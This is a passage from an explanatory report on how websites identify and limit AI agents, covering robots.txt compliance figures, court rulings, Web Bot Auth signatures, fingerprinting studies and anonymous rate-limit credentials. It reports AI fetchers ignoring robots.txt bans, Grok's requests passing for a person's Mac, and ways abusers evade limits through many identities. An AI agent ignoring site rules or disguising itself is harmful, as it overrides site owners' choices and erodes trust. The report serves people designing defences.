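TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, publishes the most quoted figures on how often bots ignore robots.txt. Its report for the first half of 2026 covers 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reported that on European sites, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that the owner had put off limits. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and a bot called Youbot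 each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name.

Earlier figures look very different. The two 2025 figures below come from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* and Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The Duke figure is for the total ban.

| Period | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Requests by bots of all kinds to one Duke site | 74% |
| April–June 2025 | Requests by AI bots to TollBit's publishers | 13% |
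| October–December 2025 | Page collection by AI bots from TollBit's publishers | 30% |
| January–June 2026 | Identified AI page fetchers on European sites | about 15% |

TollBit's 2025 figures describe requests, while the 2026 figure, as reported, describes fetchers, so the fall from 30% to 15% doesn't mean that bots became more obedient. For example, if one of ten fetchers makes 900 of a site's 1,000 requests, all to forbidden pages, and the other nine obey the rules, the violation rate is 10% by fetcher and 90% by request.

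The rate also depends on which rules exist. PPC Land points out that a low rate may only show that few site owners have heard of a bot, since it can't break a ban that nobody has set. Only 9% of European sites ban Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit also counts every request to a forbidden address, even if the operator says openly that the rule doesn't apply to its fetcher. OpenAI would call many of these requests legitimate. Impostors using ChatGPT-User's name also raise the rate, and bots that pass for people aren't counted.

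TollBit benefits commercially from high numbers because it sells publishers a paywall for bots and arranges licences for AI companies, as its *State of the Bots* page advertises. But other evidence supports its finding about ChatGPT-User. TollBit found that 42% of the pages ChatGPT-User collected in the last quarter of 2025 came from sites that had banned it, which fits with OpenAI's documentation and with the logs that Chen and colleagues collected. OpenAI changed its documentation only three weeks before the end of that quarter, so its fetcher had probably stopped obeying robots.txt before the change.

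### What courts have made of it

American copyright law forbids getting around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and IGN, argued that OpenAI broke this law by ignoring the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis sites. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He didn't decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying Ziff Davis's articles.

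A federal court in Pennsylvania had taken a different view in 2007. Healthcare Advocates, a company, had used robots.txt to make the Internet Archive hide old copies of its website, but a law firm saw some of them because the archive's system was malfunctioning. The court accepted that the file controlled access in that case, since the archive normally enforced it, but found that the law firm hadn't circumvented anything. The two rulings suggest that robots.txt counts as a barrier only when software enforces it.

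Ignoring the file can still count against a crawler's operator under other laws. In 2000 a court in California temporarily barred Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site, from crawling eBay, under the old law of trespass to property. eBay had also asked the company to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, over an agent that shops in customers' accounts, relies on laws against unauthorised computer access.

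The European Union gives robots.txt more weight. Its copyright rules let companies mine publicly available works for data unless the owner reserves that right, and for online material the reservation should be machine-readable. AI companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice promise that their training crawlers will follow robots.txt. The promise covers only training, so it doesn't settle whether fetches started by a user should follow the file too.

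*Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September 2026 to support a bill that would make AI scraping bots identify themselves.

### A better vocabulary, but still no lock

The IETF's AI Preferences group is drafting standard terms to expand the limited vocabulary of robots.txt. A site owner could use them to allow search but refuse AI training, for example, and would put them in robots.txt or send them with each page. The group had hoped to finish in August 2025, but a year later both of its documents were still drafts, with the vocabulary in its seventh revision, according to Chowdhury. The group's charter excludes authentication and enforcement, so the standard will only make owners' requests clearer.

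A clearer request would still help owners who can't block a crawler without harming their own site. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google's results. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, but fewer than 1% refuse search. Even Cloudflare, with its wide reach, dropped a plan to block crawlers that combine search and AI from September 2026 on sites that refuse training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company now asks instead, by turning the owner's refusal into a robots.txt rule, which Microsoft's search engine Bing plans to honour from early 2027.

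### The price of obeying

For nearly 30 years, robots.txt let anyone with a website set terms for crawlers without paying a gatekeeper or hiring a lawyer. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers still obeyed it and stayed off a Duke website. A voluntary rule can work when a crawler's operator is easy to identify, has publicly promised to follow the rule and loses little by doing so.

Assistants and agents lose more by obeying robots.txt. Suppose an airline bans all bots from its fare pages, and three people ask three assistants for the price of a flight to Berlin. Claude reads the ban and reports that it can't look. ChatGPT doesn't read the ban and returns a fare, and so does xAI's Grok, whose requests look like they come from a person's Mac. The person using Claude has the least useful assistant, which gives Anthropic a reason to reconsider its policy of obeying.

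If the airline then decides to enforce its ban, it can easily refuse any request that carries the name ChatGPT-User. It can't do the same to Grok without the risk of blocking real customers. The operator that disguises its fetcher therefore does best, and the one that is open about ignoring the rule comes next. Signed requests would let the airline reward honest operators for identifying themselves, but they wouldn't make anyone read robots.txt.

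## Web Bot Auth: requests signed by the agent's operator

Web Bot Auth is a protocol in which an agent's operator signs each web request the agent sends. The website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published, so an airline can tell ChatGPT's agent from a program that merely uses its name. Telephone carriers sign calls in a similar way, but they need an industry body's permission, whereas anyone with a web address can use Web Bot Auth.

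### Why names and addresses fail

Websites have long recognised bots by the user-agent header and the IP address. Any program can copy another's header. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the draft standard for Web Bot Auth, explains that even honest agents have trouble with it. An agent that drives a Chrome browser has good reason to identify itself as Chrome, so that websites send it pages that display properly. But the site also needs to know which company operates the agent, and a single header serves both purposes poorly.

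An IP address is harder to fake, because the website sends its reply there. Some operators publish the addresses their agents use, but many agents run on rented servers. If the agent booking the flight to Berlin uses a cloud browser, its address probably belongs to a data centre, and another company's agent may be using it an hour later. The published lists also go out of date as operators add and drop servers. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

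An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. That can work for a few business partners, but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

### A signed request, line by line

Suppose the flight agent's operator publishes its keys at agents.operator.example. At ten in the morning on 1 December 2026, the agent asks the airline for fares. With the long values shortened, the request looks like this:

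```
GET /fares/lisbon-berlin HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796119200; expires=1796119260;
    keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:K2qGT5sr...:
```

The last three headers belong to Web Bot Auth.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the operator publishes its keys |
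| Signature-Input | What the signature covers (in brackets), followed by its conditions |
| @authority | The website's domain name, here airline.example |
| created, expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| keyid | A hash of the public key, which shows the site which of the operator's keys to use |
| tag | A label that separates these signatures from ones made for other purposes |
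| Signature | The signature itself |

Before sending the request, the operator's software writes the covered parts and the conditions into a short text and signs it with the private key. The airline rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

This signature covers the airline's domain but not the page. Anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a request for any other page on the airline's site until it expired. To prevent this, an operator can also sign the page's address and the type of request. To sign the contents of a form, the operator also has to include a hash of them. Meunier and Major made all of this optional because most bots only fetch pages, but an agent that buys tickets has good reason to use these protections.

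The recommended maximum lifetime for a signature is 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether somebody has already used a signature.

### Finding the operator's keys

When the airline first receives a request from this operator, it reads the address in the Signature-Agent header and downloads a list of public keys, called the key directory, from a fixed location at that address. It can then store the list, perhaps for a day, and check later requests without downloading it again.

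The airline recognises the operator by the directory's address rather than by a particular key, so the operator can replace its keys regularly, publishing each new key before it deletes the old one.

The airline has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key at his own address, wait for the airline to store it, and then sign a request with it that gives ChatGPT's address. The airline would find the signature valid and attribute the request to ChatGPT.

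If the airline can't reach the directory, it can't tell whether a signature from an unfamiliar key is genuine. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than forged, and to keep using any keys they have already stored. Otherwise a technical fault at one operator could shut its agents out of every site at once.

An operator cannot cancel a stolen key immediately. It can delete the key from its directory, but a site that caches the directory for a day may accept the thief's requests until its copy expires. Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen signature, but a thief who has the key can keep making new signatures.

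One request often involves two companies, such as the agent's operator and the cloud browser company. Each can add its own signature, and the browser company's signature can cover the operator's. The airline then knows that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the operator's signature, but not whether the operator authorised the browser company to forward it.

### From Cloudflare's proposal to a working-group draft

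Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. OpenAI had already started signing requests from Operator, its browsing agent. Cloudflare also proposed an alternative in which a bot presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. It prioritized signatures because they built on an existing standard and were easier for websites to adopt.

The IETF approved a working group for the protocol in October 2025. The group had no document of its own for about ten months, although companies were already using the protocol. Visa and Mastercard, for example, built their agent payment schemes on it. On 1 September 2026 the group adopted the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. Adoption makes it the group's working text, which can still change before it becomes a standard.

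OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT's agent. Amazon signs requests from AgentCore, its service for running other companies' agents. It uses one key for the whole service and plans to give each customer its own. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of Google's agents use the protocol and that only some requests from one of them, Google-Agent, are signed. A site therefore can't yet conclude that an unsigned request in Google-Agent's name is fake. The document advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent headers too.

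Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites behind its network. According to Google, the other major content delivery networks and bot-detection services support the protocol too, and a site that uses none of them can run free software to check signatures itself. If checking would slow the site down, Google suggests sending the page before verifying the signature. A failed check then affects only the sender's later requests.

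Web Bot Auth is harder to extend to agents that run on a user's own computer, because an operator that put its private key on every customer's laptop would soon lose control of the key. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, warns that agents working inside a customer's browser or app may be indistinguishable from the customer.

### What happens to agents that don't sign

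Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender could be a person, a harmless old crawler or a fraudster. The site relies instead on names, addresses, puzzles and guesses from behaviour. Agents do badly under these methods because websites associate automation with abuse. *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to the IETF by the team behind Google's test for telling people from bots, describes agents as "guilty by association".

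Researchers have started to measure how well a site can recognise unsigned agents by their fingerprint, the combination of technical details and habits that a visitor reveals. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent ran 1,000 times on a purpose-built website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

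The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and computer, and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse. The researchers used 80% of the sessions to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, and tested it on the rest. Browser features did little to separate agents that used the same browser, but their behaviour was distinctive. The classifier detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

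Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added information about how visitors connect to the site and time their requests. They tested six agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with people and three conventional crawlers. Their classifier identified every type correctly once it had all the data. After only three requests, its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was a little over 60%, where 100% is perfect.

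Results on a real website would probably be worse. Both teams built their own test sites, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. Wang and colleagues also tested on only about 109 human sessions, so even if their detector had misjudged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. Suppose an airline's site has 10,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents. A detector that catches every agent but also flags 3% of the people would flag 100 agents and 297 people, so about three in four flagged visitors would be people.

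This kind of detection also reduces privacy, because the site must record how everybody types and moves the mouse. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. A fingerprint also identifies the agent's software rather than the person using it, so a fraudster's copy of a popular agent is likely to look like everybody else's.

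### Whether it pays to declare

An operator has little reason to identify its agents if websites then treat them worse. The best evidence on this is *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Canadian company Evolutionairy AI that tests shops instead of agents. The researchers visited shops with two programs that gave an honest name and a link to the company in the user-agent header. One only downloaded pages, and the other was an automated browser without a visible window. Neither signed its requests. When a site blocked either program, the researchers recorded the block and didn't try to get around it.

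The test covered 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors name as clients. At 105 of them (18.9%), neither program could read even the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

The researchers also looked for a specific offer at each of four large merchants. An airline, a resort and a hotel blocked both programs from the pages with the offers. The researchers then had an AI assistant operate an ordinary browser on a person's own device while the person watched and approved each step. This browser didn't identify the assistant to the sites, and it could read all three. The fourth merchant, a subscription service, showed its public pages to the automated browser but sent the simpler program an empty page.

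The browser differed from the two programs in more than its name, so the test didn't isolate the effect of honesty. The research programs were also unknown, and the shops might have admitted a well-known agent with a valid signature. Each of the four detailed results comes from one day of observation from Ontario. But a small operator deciding whether to declare its agents could reasonably conclude that shops will admit an ordinary browser and turn away a new agent that identifies itself honestly.

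An agent that is allowed into a site may still be unable to make a purchase. In a wider assessment of 330 online stores, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could establish the full price at only 18. The resort, for instance, listed a nightly rate without stating whether it included tax. An agent with a €200 limit can't tell whether such an offer is within budget.

### Cloudflare's lists and the gatekeeper criticism

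Signing is more likely to benefit an operator that is also on a list websites trust. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, which mostly work for the company that runs them, as OpenAI's training crawler does. In August 2025 it added a category for signed agents, which follow the instructions of individual users. *The age of agents*, Lee's announcement for Cloudflare, names the first four as ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also promised its large customers a setting to allow or block all signed agents as a group.

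Applications to Cloudflare have grown quickly, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*. But a place on the list doesn't guarantee access. Cloudflare's own cloud browser signs its requests but still always gets a bot score of 1, the lowest possible, so a site that blocks low scores has to make an exception to let it in.

Critics object to one company keeping the list. The blogger positiveblue, in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, calls the system "vendor approval not an internet protocol". Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* compares Cloudflare to a toll booth, though Bright Data sells data collected from websites and loses business when sites block bots. Agent Community accepts that the signatures solve a real problem but argues that Cloudflare has built its service to suit its own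 business. Cloudflare checks the signatures, sets the policy and supplies the traffic statistics, so agents that aren't on its list start at a disadvantage. Agent Community would prefer a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one company.

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) responds to the worry about lock-in with a format that anyone can use to publish a competing list. Each list is a text file containing the web addresses of operators' key directories. A university could publish a list of research crawlers, and an airline could combine it with someone else's list of booking agents. Operators can also publish a card with a contact address, the agent's purpose and the number of requests to expect. Cloudflare publishes its own list in this format so websites outside its network can use it too.

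Cloudflare is right that the protocol has no gatekeeper, since an operator can sign without anyone's permission and any website can check the signature and decide for itself. But many site owners on Cloudflare's network probably never change the default settings, so a competing list won't help a new agent much unless those owners choose to use it. The format is also less far along in standardization than the signatures. In September 2026 it was still a proposal from individual engineers, not a document of the IETF's working group.

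Somebody has to keep a list of operators that behave well, because a banned operator can register a new domain for about ten dollars and publish new keys there. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. Having several lists with published criteria would spread the power to decide which operators to trust more widely than having one, but a new operator would still have to earn a place on them.

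### Intentions and users

An airline that has verified a signature still doesn't know what the agent will do. Reyzelman (2026) points out in *Intent, Not Identity* that Web Bot Auth will show a website who is visiting, but not whether to let them in. The flight agent's signature is equally valid whether the agent buys the right ticket, buys the one for €340, or reserves 50 seats and abandons them. The operator can also sign a statement of the agent's purpose, but the airline then has only the operator's word for it.

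Loosemore therefore recommends checking what the user has permitted as well as who signed the request. Whatever those checks show, the website should apply its own limits to important actions, such as capping spending or asking the user to confirm. These limits also work when an agent doesn't sign its requests.

The airline doesn't learn which user is behind the agent either. Meunier and Major left users out of the protocol and warn against giving individuals their own keys, which websites could use to track them. Flanagan (2026) raises the same concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asking after an IETF meeting in San Francisco what identifying agents will mean for the people they act for.

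But the same signature can cover both honest and dishonest users of an operator's agent. Google's reCAPTCHA team told the IETF that this makes abuse much harder to fight, because a few bad users damage the operator's reputation and sites may punish all its users. The team wanted a way to tell users apart without learning who they are. Amazon's planned keys will separate the companies that use AgentCore, but not the people behind each agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account. Without something like it, an airline that receives 1,000 fake reservations through ChatGPT's agent has to ask OpenAI to find the culprit, accept the reservations, or block everyone who uses the agent.

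## Limiting each user without revealing who they are

An operator's signature covers all its users, so a website needs another way to single out an abusive user. Engineers have proposed several ways to limit each user without revealing who they are. The proposals differ mainly in how much they hide and how long a ban lasts.

### How a rate limit works

Websites often limit requests with a token bucket. The site keeps a count of up to b tokens for each party. Each request uses one token, and a party that runs out has to wait for more. The site adds r tokens a minute until the count is back at b.

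In any period of t minutes, a party can make at most b + rt requests, because it starts with no more than b tokens and receives no more than rt. If an airline sets b at 20 and r at 10 a minute, an agent can make up to 30 requests in the first minute and 620 in the first hour. The initial 20 tokens let a person open a dozen fares at once, and the slow refill prevents a program from copying the whole timetable in an afternoon.

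The formula applies to each identity, so an attacker can defeat it by creating many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. If the airline allows each identity 10 requests a minute, an attacker with 1,000 identities can send 10,000 a minute without breaking the limit.

The cap therefore limits a user only to the extent that new identities are expensive. A thousand web domains at $10 each cost $10,000. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) mentions a $100 payment as one condition for registering a bot, which would raise the total to $100,000. The cost per request also depends on how quickly the airline bans an identity. If it bans each one after 100 requests, a $10 identity adds 10 cents to each request and a $100 identity adds a dollar. Either price would deter somebody who wants to copy a million fares, but probably not a fraudster who needs only a few requests to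 empty an account.

Some identities are getting easier to obtain. Chatterjee (2026) announced in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that any agent can open a temporary account and put a program online within seconds. This is handy for developers, but if a site gave each such account its own limit, an agent could largely avoid the limit by opening more accounts.

A single cap for a whole operator causes the opposite problem. Suppose the airline accepts 1,000 requests a minute from one operator, whose 400 honest users make 800 between them. Then another user starts sending 5,000 a minute. If the airline drops the excess at random, about 17% of requests get through, including about 138 of the honest users' 800 and 862 of the abuser's 5,000.

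Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that the company often responds to an attack with an outright block, which here would shut out all 400 honest users.

### Cloudflare's trilemma

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that a system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. In a decentralised system, no single body decides who takes part. In an anonymous one, websites can't tell who a user is, and in an accountable one, users face consequences for misbehaviour.

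The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can return with a new account and a clean record. "Log in with" buttons are decentralised and accountable, but they require an account and let a third party see which sites the user visits. Cloudflare thinks combining anonymity with accountability probably requires a governing body with enforceable rules, and it knows of no widely used system that does this for users.

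Yet Cloudflare also calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, so it is trying to build a system that its own trilemma rules out. The trilemma is a rule of thumb, and newer designs test whether it holds.

### Anonymous tokens

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, lets a user prove that they passed an earlier check without revealing who they are. Cloudflare has supported it since 2019. For an agent that searches for flights, it could work like this:

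1. The user logs in to the agent's operator, which allows each account 100 tokens an hour.
2. The user's software picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer that the airline trusts.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature make up one token.
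5. The agent attaches the token to a request. The airline checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't seen the number before.

A toy version of the RSA signature scheme shows how an issuer can sign a number without seeing it. Every result in this version is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

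Suppose the random number is 5. The software picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28. The software divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the airline sees only 5 and 14. They can't match these even if they compare records. If the random number had been 13 and the secret 4, the issuer would have seen the same 7 and 28. Real tokens use numbers of more than 600 digits.

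The airline learns only that the user is within the operator's limit. The operator still knows what its own agent does, at least when the agent runs on the operator's servers.

The scheme's weak point is banning abusive users. A user who attacks the airline with the third of 100 tokens still has 97 left, and nobody can cancel them. The airline can't report the culprit to the operator because nobody can trace a spent token to an account, so it can only put pressure on the operator as a whole. Cloudflare expects operators to be careful because an issuer can stop trusting an operator that hands out too many tokens.

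### Credits that run down

Two newer designs replace the stack of tokens with one reusable credential. With an anonymous rate-limited credential, the user contacts the issuer once and can then make up to a fixed number of requests, several at a time. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single tokens of a fast existing type. Nobody can cancel this credential early either.

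The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted the idea in October 2025, according to the history of the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) describes how to issue the credentials. The group stopped work on 22 July 2026, having found no attractive version that would prevent a future quantum computer from linking a user's requests to each other.

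Anonymous credit tokens make bans possible. Suppose the airline gives each new visitor 100 credits and charges 1 for a fare search and 20 for holding a seat. With each request, the agent proves that its balance covers the charge. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The airline then cancels the old credential and issues a new one with a lower balance.

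The airline never sees the balance itself. If it did, it could guess that a visitor who arrives with 63 credits is the one who left with 63 the day before.

A fraudster runs out of credits after holding five seats, while an ordinary user can make 100 searches. If the airline is sure a request is part of an attack, it can refuse to issue a new credential, which locks out the user without identifying them.

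But an agent can't send its next request until the new credential arrives, and each request carries almost 2 kilobytes of extra data. In the versions that Cloudflare tested, the issuer and the website also have to share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on websites behind Cloudflare. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) drafted a standard in February, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, but as individuals and not for an IETF working group.

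### Vouching for visitors to other websites

Somebody has to decide who gets the first 100 credits, or an attacker could keep using them up and getting another 100. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a plan with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify for Private Access Control Tokens. Websites that know their users well would give them anonymous tokens, which the users' browsers could show to other websites.

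Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, describe how such a system could work. A website where the user has an account or has paid for something acts as an "anchor" and gives the user's software an endorsement. When the user's agent first visits the airline, it exchanges the endorsement for a credential. The airline learns that one of the anchors it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which one. The airline accepts each endorsement only once, so the user can't reuse one to get more credits. It can then raise or lower the user's access based on the user's behavior.

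An agent can use its user's credential, but the user then bears the consequences of what the agent does. If the agent holds 50 seats and abandons them, the airline may turn the user away too. This is harsh when a malicious web page has tricked the agent. Schlesinger and colleagues also allow separate anchors for agents, which would protect the user's own access but show the airline that the visitor is an agent.

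Rescorla and Barnes apply the same approach to bots in general. An anchor could check that a bot's operator is a registered company, for example. The bot can then use one endorsement at any number of websites, but only once at each within a set period. A site can't recognise a banned bot after the period ends, so a ban can't last any longer than that. They accept that their design can't support lists of banned bots or audits of what a bot has done. In exchange, a website can't favour one of an anchor's customers over another, such as a large company over a start-up.

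In principle, MoLE meets all three goals of the trilemma, since any website can be an anchor, users stay anonymous, and abusers lose access. But each additional anchor that the airline trusts weakens the limit. A person with accounts at 20 of them can get 20 credentials, which turns a limit of 10 requests a minute into 200. Attackers will also look for the anchor with the weakest checks, which the airline can't easily identify because the exchange hides which anchor was used.

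Accountability is also limited, because an abuser loses access but remains unknown. An airline with 1,000 fake reservations, for example, can't bill anyone for them. The trilemma therefore seems too pessimistic about rate limits, where losing access is enough punishment, but about right for harm that somebody has to pay for.

The system is a long way from a standard. The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE, but not a working group.

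### Hashed User ID

Cloudflare's customers can already use a much simpler method. When an agent logs in to its user's account at the airline, Cloudflare hashes the username and attaches the result, a Hashed User ID, to the account's activity. Cloudflare makes a separate ID for each domain, so the same person has one at the airline and another at a hotel. The airline's staff can see the activity linked to an ID and block that ID, using a dashboard that Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) introduced in October.

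Cloudflare built this method to fight fraud in general, and in November recommended it for agents too. According to Rijo, the company reasons that websites should be able to hold people accountable when they act through an agent, just as if they had visited in person. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to develop open standards for this, without naming its members.

The method needs nothing from the agent's operator, but it works only when the agent logs in, and many agents can search for fares without logging in. It also gives users little privacy from the airline, which already knows the username. The hash mainly makes it harder to follow people from one site to another. It needs a secret key to do this, because otherwise anyone could hash a list of email addresses and look for matches.

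A ban is more effective when the user has a reason to keep the account. A fraudster can open another account with a new email address, although Cloudflare offers checks for throwaway addresses to make this harder. A customer whose account holds ten years of frequent-flyer points has more to lose from a ban.

### Registered pseudonyms

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose giving each agent something like a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but lets the authorities find the car's owner. The proposal comes from a workshop they held with 25 participants in August 2026.

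A person or company registers an agent with an independent registry, which records who is legally responsible for it and gives the agent a pseudonym. Hadfield and colleagues call this a "pairwise" identifier, which in identity standards means that the agent has a different pseudonym for each party it deals with, so the airline and the hotel can't match them. The airline can ignore the pseudonym, check that it exists, or ask the registry for more information. If the agent causes harm, the airline can ask for the responsible person's name. A neutral third party could hold such data and release it only after due legal process.

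The registry would also keep an agent profile. According to Hadfield and colleagues, a standard profile should include:

- the AI models behind the agent, the evaluations they have been through, and the company that provides the agent
- the person or company the agent acts for
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
- other relevant details, such as the agent's purpose

The €200 limit on the flight to Berlin would belong in the third item.

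Blocking a pseudonym achieves little if its owner can register another. The registry could prevent this by telling the airline whether a new pseudonym belongs to someone the airline has already banned, without naming the person. Even then, an abuser can register in a relative's name or through a new company, as some banned telephone carriers did.

| | Privacy Pass tokens | Credit tokens | Hashed User ID | Registered pseudonym |
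|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An issuer, once the operator has checked the account | The website or its delivery network | Cloudflare | A registry |
| What the website learns | The user is within a limit | The user has enough credit | Which account is acting | Somebody is answerable, plus any profile data it may see |
| What a ban does | Refuses one request | Ends the credential | Blocks the account | Blocks the agent, and the registry can name its owner |
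| How an abuser gets back in | Spends the remaining tokens | Finds another anchor | Opens a new account | Registers under another name |

A website can combine these methods. For example, an airline could accept anonymous credits for fare searches and require an account or a registered pseudonym to hold a seat. It needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, so anonymity matters mostly before the purchase.

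### Copied and merged agents

An operator can copy an agent in an instant, change the copy, or merge two agents into one. Hadfield and colleagues therefore require identifiers to track an agent's ancestry and permissions, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't explain how to do this.

Copies of an agent cause little trouble if the limit applies to the user rather than to each copy. Fifty copies allowed 10 requests a minute each can make 500 a minute in total, but only 10 if they share the user's allowance. Anonymous tokens enforce a shared limit automatically, because each token works only once, however many copies hold it. With credit tokens, once one copy spends a credential, the others can't use it, so an honest user with ten agents searching at once would need ten credentials or would have to make the agents take turns. Copies that log in to the same account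 share a Hashed User ID, so a limit on that ID covers them all.

Merging is harder to handle because an agent that combines two users' agents could use both allowances, and with anonymous tokens no website would detect this. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge a related weakness, which is that bots working on different websites can pool their limits. A registry would need a rule for merged agents, which should probably hold both owners responsible and keep any restriction that applied to either agent. Otherwise, a banned agent could escape its ban by merging with an unrestricted one.

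### Privacy objections

A system that can prove one fact about a user can prove others. Cloudflare concedes that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A website that accepts proof of a solved puzzle today might later demand proof of an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare replies that websites already check visitors in worse ways, by fingerprinting them or making them log in. An explicit request at least shows the user what the site is checking, and browsers could limit such requests.

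That reply is only partly convincing, because a website may turn away a user who refuses. Anonymous proofs also seem harmless, so websites may ask for more of them, and each fact a user proves makes that user easier to pick out. Among a million people, only about one will match three unrelated facts that are each true of one person in a hundred. Limits built into browsers would protect people better than consent, since a website can't punish one user for a restriction that applies to everybody.

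Registries create a different risk, because a list of who is behind every agent would be valuable to thieves, governments and advertisers. Hadfield and colleagues accept the risk, particularly for central registries, and recommend collecting little data and setting clear rules for its use. But a registry has to keep the link between each pseudonym and its owner, which is the most sensitive part of its data. If websites check pseudonyms with the registry, its operator could also learn which sites each person's agents visit. Several competing registries would limit the damage from a single leak, though a user banned from one could then try another. It seems reasonable to accept this risk for large payments but not for reading the news.

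These systems could also shut people out. If issuers gave tokens only to devices whose manufacturer vouches for them, people with older devices would get none. Existing checks already shut people out to some extent. Pixel Envy's *Cloudflare Blocking Privacy Focused Users From Accessing Third-Party Websites* quotes a Register report that Cloudflare treats unusual browsers and operating systems as suspicious, and that the people it blocks have few ways to complain. The day after the June announcement, rud.is (2026) warned that the web doesn't need "another trust oligopoly".

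Cloudflare proposes testing any new method by whether anyone in the world could build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". It is a good test, but Cloudflare can't make other companies apply it. Each website will choose which anchors to trust, and most will probably choose the few large companies where nearly all their customers already have accounts. People without those accounts would still face puzzles and blocks.

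## Capability attestation: what an agent can prove about itself

An airline can limit what its users do without knowing anything about the software that books their tickets. Before it accepts an agent, it may want to know which AI model the agent runs, how much the agent may spend and whether it can read a fare table correctly. The operator can answer these questions, but the airline would have to trust the answers. Hardware can prove which model and other software an agent runs, and a signature can prove what somebody has allowed it to do, but nobody has a reliable way to prove how it will behave.

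### Composition, permission and behaviour

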